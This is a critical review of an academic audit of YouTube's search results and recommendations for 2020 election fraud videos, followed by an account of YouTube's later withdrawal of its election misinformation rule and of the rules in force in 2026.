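The paper tests the differences between seed types with F, which compares the variation between types with the variation within them. The values are very large, such as 4,035 for Democrats, and much of that size comes from including the seeds in the scores. The tests also appear to treat every trail as an independent observation, although the trails all came from the same few seeds and accounts. Trails from the same seed probably share some videos, and trails from the same account share one person's history. For comparing seed types, the effective sample is closer to 15 seeds of each type than to thousands of trails.

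The number of trails is also unclear. The degrees of freedom reported with the tests imply about 8,600 trails in total. The team says it used only the standard window at this stage, but 99 people and 45 seeds would produce at most 4,455 trails from that window. The standard and incognito windows together would produce up to 8,910, so the incognito trails may have been included by mistake.

These problems matter most for the smaller differences between political groups. Juneja and colleagues report that independents got more misinformation than Democrats in trails from supporting seeds (p = 0.002 for the test across all three groups), and that Republicans got more than Democrats in trails from neutral seeds (p = 0.01). With only 26 to 39 people in each group, a few unusual accounts could produce these differences. The team could have averaged each person's trails before comparing the groups,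 or used a mixed-effects model, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same people and seeds. Either method would probably have given larger p-values, so these group differences are tentative and need testing in a bigger study.

### Homepages

Playing the trails barely changed participants' homepages. The team scored the top ten recommendations on each homepage before and after the trails and averaged the change for each political group and seed type. Eight of the nine averages were between −0.014 and 0.01, smaller than the 0.018 that a single supporting video in tenth place would add. The largest change was −0.06, for independents after opposing seeds.

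The direction of the changes is uncertain. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the score after the trail from the score before it, so a negative result should mean that the homepage moved toward the fraud claims. Juneja and colleagues instead describe a negative result as a move toward opposing videos. Either the formula or the description must be wrong, and it isn't clear which. The researchers still draw conclusions from some of the signs, such as that Democrats' homepages contained more supporting videos after neutral trails. That average change was 0.002, which would be too small to interpret even if the sign were certain.

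### What participants expected

Before the audit, the team asked participants how much they thought YouTube personalizes what it shows. For search results, 34.3% said to a great extent and 46.5% said somewhat. For up-next recommendations, 51.5% said to a great extent. Juneja and colleagues contrast these answers with their finding that search results were hardly personalized. They argue that users don't understand the algorithms well and that YouTube should explain them better. But the survey asked about YouTube search in general, while the audit ran only election searches, for which YouTube says it ranks authoritative sources higher. Participants may have been right about searches on other topics, such as music or recipes.

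Participants were fairly cautious about trusting YouTube's results. About 19% trusted the credibility of search results to a great extent, and 14% said the same of up-next recommendations. Juneja and colleagues consider even this level of trust a problem, because the up-next recommendations still contained some misinformation.

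## What the findings say about enforcement, and the withdrawal of the rule

Juneja and colleagues conclude that YouTube was "largely successful in removing election misinformation from its searches" but could improve its up-next recommendations. However, the audit didn't measure removal, because a video claiming election fraud that was missing from the top ten results might have been gone from YouTube or might have been further down the list. YouTube had promised to remove videos that broke its rule, limit borderline ones and raise authoritative sources, and the audit has much better evidence on the last two promises than on the first.

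### Removing videos that broke the rule

The paper includes two counts of missing videos, both by-products of other work. The first comes from VoterFraud2020, the dataset that supplied the seeds. About 8,900 of its 12,000 videos were still up when the team checked, so roughly a quarter had disappeared. Uploaders had made some of these private, and the paper doesn't say how many YouTube took down. Some of the missing videos may have been accurate, because the dataset also includes videos that people shared to dispute the fraud claims.

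The second count, given in a footnote, is that 67 of the 124 videos labeled as supporting the fraud claims in the classifier's training set were no longer on YouTube when the team did its analysis. Annotators used a separate label for videos they couldn't open, so these 67 were presumably still online when they were labeled. If YouTube took them down, it was still removing fraud videos long after the vote. But Juneja and colleagues don't report how many opposing or neutral videos disappeared over the same period, so the loss can't be compared with a normal rate. YouTube also terminated whole channels, sometimes for breaking its rules on other subjects such as COVID-19, and any election videos on those channels would have disappeared too.

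A bigger problem is that the "supporting" label is much broader than the rule, which covered only videos uploaded on or after December 9, 2020 that claimed fraud or errors had changed the outcome. One of the paper's examples of a supporting video is a live stream of a Georgia Senate committee hearing dated December 3, which YouTube could leave up without breaking its promise. One of the supporting seeds was a clip titled *Joe Biden says he's built most extensive "voter fraud" org in history*, which is not a claim that fraud decided the election.

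The team could have narrowed this gap. They had publication dates, which they tried as an input to their classifier, so they could have counted the supporting videos uploaded after the rule began. Checking those by hand for the claim that fraud changed the outcome would have produced a list of likely violations. Without that check, the 431 supporting videos in the full collection might include hundreds that YouTube should have removed, or almost none.

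According to *YouTube does an about-face on election denial videos* (Love, 2023), YouTube reported in December 2022 that it had taken down more than 10,000 videos related to the midterms, some of them for claiming that the 2020 election was stolen. These removals show that YouTube was using the rule, but the total doesn't show what share of the violations it caught.

The best evidence that the removals had an effect comes from Twitter, where researchers at New York University tracked links to YouTube. Wenn (2023), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that false election content from YouTube fell below 20% of election-related content on Twitter in the two weeks after December 8, 2020, and to around 5% by Inauguration Day. Megan Brown, the study's senior researcher, cautioned that the researchers couldn't confirm that YouTube's policy caused the drop. Twitter's suspensions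 could have contributed. About 1,400 of the VoterFraud2020 videos still on YouTube had been shared by users whom Twitter suspended.

### Limiting the reach of borderline videos

The audit tested this promise more directly because it recorded what YouTube recommended. After a fraud video, about 2 to 4% of the recommendations supported the fraud claims. That's consistent with YouTube limiting such videos, but YouTube never said how low the figure should be, and nobody had taken the same measurement before the promise.

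*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2026) helps show what YouTube's recommendations look like without a special effort against fraud claims. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues recruited 1,639 American YouTube users in fall 2020. Each signed in to their own account and started from one of 24 randomly assigned videos. Some then clicked on whatever interested them, and others followed a fixed rule, as in the earlier study by Bisbee and colleagues. In both groups, the political leaning of the current video strongly predicted the leaning of the next recommendations, and the influence of earlier videos faded quickly. They found no sign that YouTube led people to increasingly extreme videos.

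If YouTube normally recommends more of the same, fraud videos should have led to other fraud videos fairly often. In the recommendation trails of Juneja and colleagues, opposing videos did lead to other opposing videos fairly often, but fraud videos mostly didn't lead to more fraud videos. YouTube may have been holding back fraud videos specifically, or the trails may have stayed on channels such as Fox News that cover many other subjects. A future audit could distinguish between these explanations by also starting trails from Fox News videos on another narrow subject, such as a single court case, and checking how quickly the trails left that subject.

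Brown and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the small differences between political groups in the 2023 paper. In their study, Republicans were shown more conservative videos than other people only when participants chose what to click. When participants followed a fixed rule, as TubeCapture did, the difference disappeared. This isn't a direct test, because they measured political leaning rather than misinformation, and did so two years earlier, but their sample was more than 16 times as large.

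### Raising authoritative sources

The search results fit this promise well, since CNN and NBC News appeared for more of the queries than any smaller outlet did. But YouTube's page explaining its election policies named CNN and Fox News as authoritative voices that it raises in search results and "Up next" panels. In the audit, Fox News was the largest source of videos supporting the fraud claims, both in search results and in the trails. The Daily Mail came second in search results, and Fox Business came second in the trails.

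The promises therefore conflict when a Fox News segment promotes the fraud claims, since the segment comes from a source YouTube said it would raise and may contain the kind of material it said it would limit. YouTube would presumably count such a segment as a success in its statistics on authoritative sources, while the audit counts it as misinformation. The classifier took account of each channel's politics, so it may have exaggerated Fox's share. Even so, Juneja and colleagues could have reported how many of the supporting videos came from established news organizations. If most did, stricter treatment of obscure channels wouldn't have removed much of the remaining misinformation.

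Recommendations may also favor news organizations less than search does. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) audited the "National News" section of YouTube in France, using bots with no viewing history. The bots ran more than 12,000 sessions between January and April 2022, during the presidential campaign. In each session, a bot played a random video from the section, then let autoplay choose the next four. The recommendations favored YouTube creators over established outlets, and newspapers and radio stations did worse than television. Politicians from the far left and far right were disproportionately visible.

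This doesn't contradict the American search results, because it concerns a different country and a different part of YouTube. Politicians' own channels are also reasonable to recommend during a campaign, and seeing them isn't the same as seeing misinformation. But it is a reason not to assume that YouTube promotes news organizations everywhere because it does so in American election searches. The American trails are another reason, since much of the debunking in them came from late-night comedy shows rather than news organizations.

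### What the researchers recommended

Juneja and colleagues want outsiders to audit platforms repeatedly, because having a policy doesn't show that a company enforces it. They suggest that future audits follow the same people across several platforms and survey their political views. They also ask YouTube to give viewers more context, such as fact-checks and credibility information, and to help them understand personalization, perhaps by letting them see other people's recommendations.

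Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra's main proposal for the trails is that YouTube should recommend more debunking videos after fraud videos. They cite Tomlein and colleagues' finding that watching debunking videos can undo a filter bubble. But the bots in that study watched whatever they were programmed to watch, and TubeCapture played each recommendation automatically. A person who believes the election was stolen might not sit through a comedian mocking the idea. Neither study measured whether changing what YouTube recommends changes what people believe. Before adopting the proposal widely, YouTube could test whether viewers of fraud videos watch the debunking videos, and whether straight news reports work better than comedy.

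### YouTube drops the rule

The team presented the audit at the CHI conference in late April 2023. On June 2, YouTube stopped removing false claims that widespread fraud, errors or glitches occurred in the 2020 or other past US presidential elections. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023), YouTube accepted that removing these videos "does curb some misinformation" but said this could also restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". It noted that it had removed tens of thousands of videos under the rule and that the 2024 campaigns were well underway.

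YouTube said it would keep showing authoritative sources prominently in search and recommendations. It also kept its bans on misleading people about how to vote, on false claims that could discourage voting, and on encouraging interference in elections. YouTube didn't mention borderline content in the announcement, so it was unclear whether it would still limit the fraud videos it had stopped removing.

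Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies disinformation, told Wenn that the decision seemed arbitrary because YouTube gave no evidence on whether the old policy had reduced the risk. Linvill added that YouTube would probably benefit, since false stories spread faster and bring in more views. Kate Starbird of the University of Washington noted that fraud claims had helped motivate the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, yet platforms had responded by moderating such claims less. Starbird suggested that this might reflect a successful effort to equate moderation with censorship.

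There was also a case for withdrawing the rule. Reason's *YouTube Abandons Election Misinformation Policy That Censored Political Speech* objected that a video could break the rule if its creator didn't call out or correct the false claims in it. That was a real drawback, because it made reporting on what politicians say riskier. But it might have justified a clearer exception for news and commentary rather than dropping the whole rule.

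Linvill's objection seems right to me. YouTube's argument depends on how much harm the removals prevented, and YouTube published nothing on that. The audit can't be used to estimate that harm, since it measured what YouTube showed people and not what they did afterwards.

The advocacy group Media Matters counted 286 videos with false claims about the 2020, 2022 or 2024 elections on 30 prominent right-wing channels between May and August 2024, according to Popular Science's *YouTube is full of election lies, and no one is stopping it* (2024). The videos had at least 44 million views in total, and 77 of the videos came from Rudy Giuliani. The group chose channels where it expected to find such claims, and it counted some that the old rule wouldn't have covered, such as the claim that Kamala Harris took the Democratic nomination in a "coup". Without a matching count from before June 2023, we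 can't tell how many of these videos were there because YouTube withdrew the rule. Rerunning the 2022 audit with the same searches and seeds would have been a better test.

### The offer to banned creators

In September 2025, Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators could return if YouTube had terminated their channels for repeatedly breaking election or COVID-19 rules it had since dropped. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* names Dan Bongino, then deputy director of the FBI, among those banned. Alphabet's lawyers also wrote that senior Biden administration officials had "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" to get YouTube to remove pandemic videos that didn't break its policies.

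The Washington Times (2025) reported this as Alphabet blaming the Biden administration for bans over both the pandemic and the 2020 election. But the passage about pressure concerns pandemic videos. YouTube announced its election rule in December 2020, when Donald Trump was still president, so pressure from the Biden administration can't explain why YouTube introduced it.

Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed even the account of the pandemic. In a letter published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025), he wrote that the committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees and that none had described coercion. He also noted that, within days of Alphabet's letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account, and he asked what the Trump administration had promised or threatened. The timing suggests a deal but doesn't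 prove one. Several of the quoted employees said only that they couldn't recall any pressure, so others may have been pressured. But the employees faced criminal penalties for lying to Congress, while Raskin described Alphabet's letter as unsworn.

YouTube later offered less than the headlines about restoring accounts suggested. Under a pilot program, some banned creators can ask for a new channel a year or more after losing the old one. YouTube decides case by case, and creators don't get their subscribers or videos back, but they can upload old videos again if these fit the current rules. A video alleging election fraud that YouTube removed in 2021 could therefore return legitimately with a new address and upload date, and anyone repeating the audit from the original list of videos would miss it.

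### The rules in 2026

YouTube has since dropped its remaining bans on false claims about past elections. A version of its *Elections misinformation policies* from after the 2023 change still covered the 2021 German election and three Brazilian ones. By August 28, 2025, the policy covered only Brazilian elections, and YouTube deleted that part too, as Duong (2025) recorded in *YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections*.

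The March 2026 version of YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* bans misleading people about how to vote, making false claims about candidates' eligibility, and encouraging interference in elections. It still bans false claims that could "materially discourage voting", which might cover some fraud claims. But the older version listed the claim that non-citizen voting had decided past elections as an example of a violation, and the new one doesn't.

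YouTube also allows exceptions for videos in the public interest, including "congressional or parliamentary proceedings" and campaign speeches. It added these examples in December 2025, according to *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025). The Georgia hearing that Juneja and colleagues labeled as misinformation would probably qualify for an exception today, even if YouTube still had the old rule.

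Some of the standards aren't public. In December 2024, YouTube told moderators to leave up public-interest videos if no more than half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter, according to Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*. The figures come from training materials seen by The New York Times. An auditor who knew only the published rules would count some of these videos as missed violations, even though YouTube's moderators were following their instructions.

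In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Google's head of trust and safety, Laurie Richardson (2026), described bans on misleading voters about how, when and where to vote. Richardson also promised to highlight official voting information and Associated Press results, mainly in Google's search engine and its Gemini app. Richardson didn't mention fraud claims, limiting borderline videos or raising news organizations on YouTube. YouTube may still be limiting borderline videos and raising news organizations, but it gave outsiders much less to check than it had in 2020 or 2022.

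### Auditing without a rule

An audit can't show that a company is breaking a rule it has already dropped. If Juneja and colleagues repeated their study today and found three times as many videos claiming election fraud, YouTube could reply that it allows them. The new results would still show what YouTube recommends, and comparing them with the 2022 results would help identify what changed after the rule ended. Auditors can also choose a standard that the company doesn't control, such as the accuracy of the top results, but they then have to defend that standard themselves.

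A law can provide such a standard. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their recommendation systems pose to civic discourse and media pluralism, as Figeac and colleagues note. Article 37 also requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Companies can't drop these duties the way they can drop a promise made in a blog post, and regulators can fine those that ignore them.

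But the Act doesn't generally ban false claims that are legal, and it doesn't force a platform to keep a rule against them. YouTube dropped its ban on fraud claims about the German election while the Act was in force. Alphabet nevertheless warned in its September 2025 letter that European rules could force companies to remove lawful content, according to Brussels Signal's *EU rules risk silencing lawful speech across the globe, Google warns* (2025). The warning has some basis, because "civic discourse" is a vague term and a cautious company might remove too much to satisfy a regulator. It's a weaker objection to the parts of the Act that only require platforms to disclose information.

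Article 40 is the most useful of those for a study like this one. It lets approved researchers request data that platforms don't publish. Records of which videos YouTube removed, when, and under which rule would have settled the question that the counts of missing videos couldn't. But the research must concern risks within the European Union, so a team studying an American election would still need volunteers and a browser extension.
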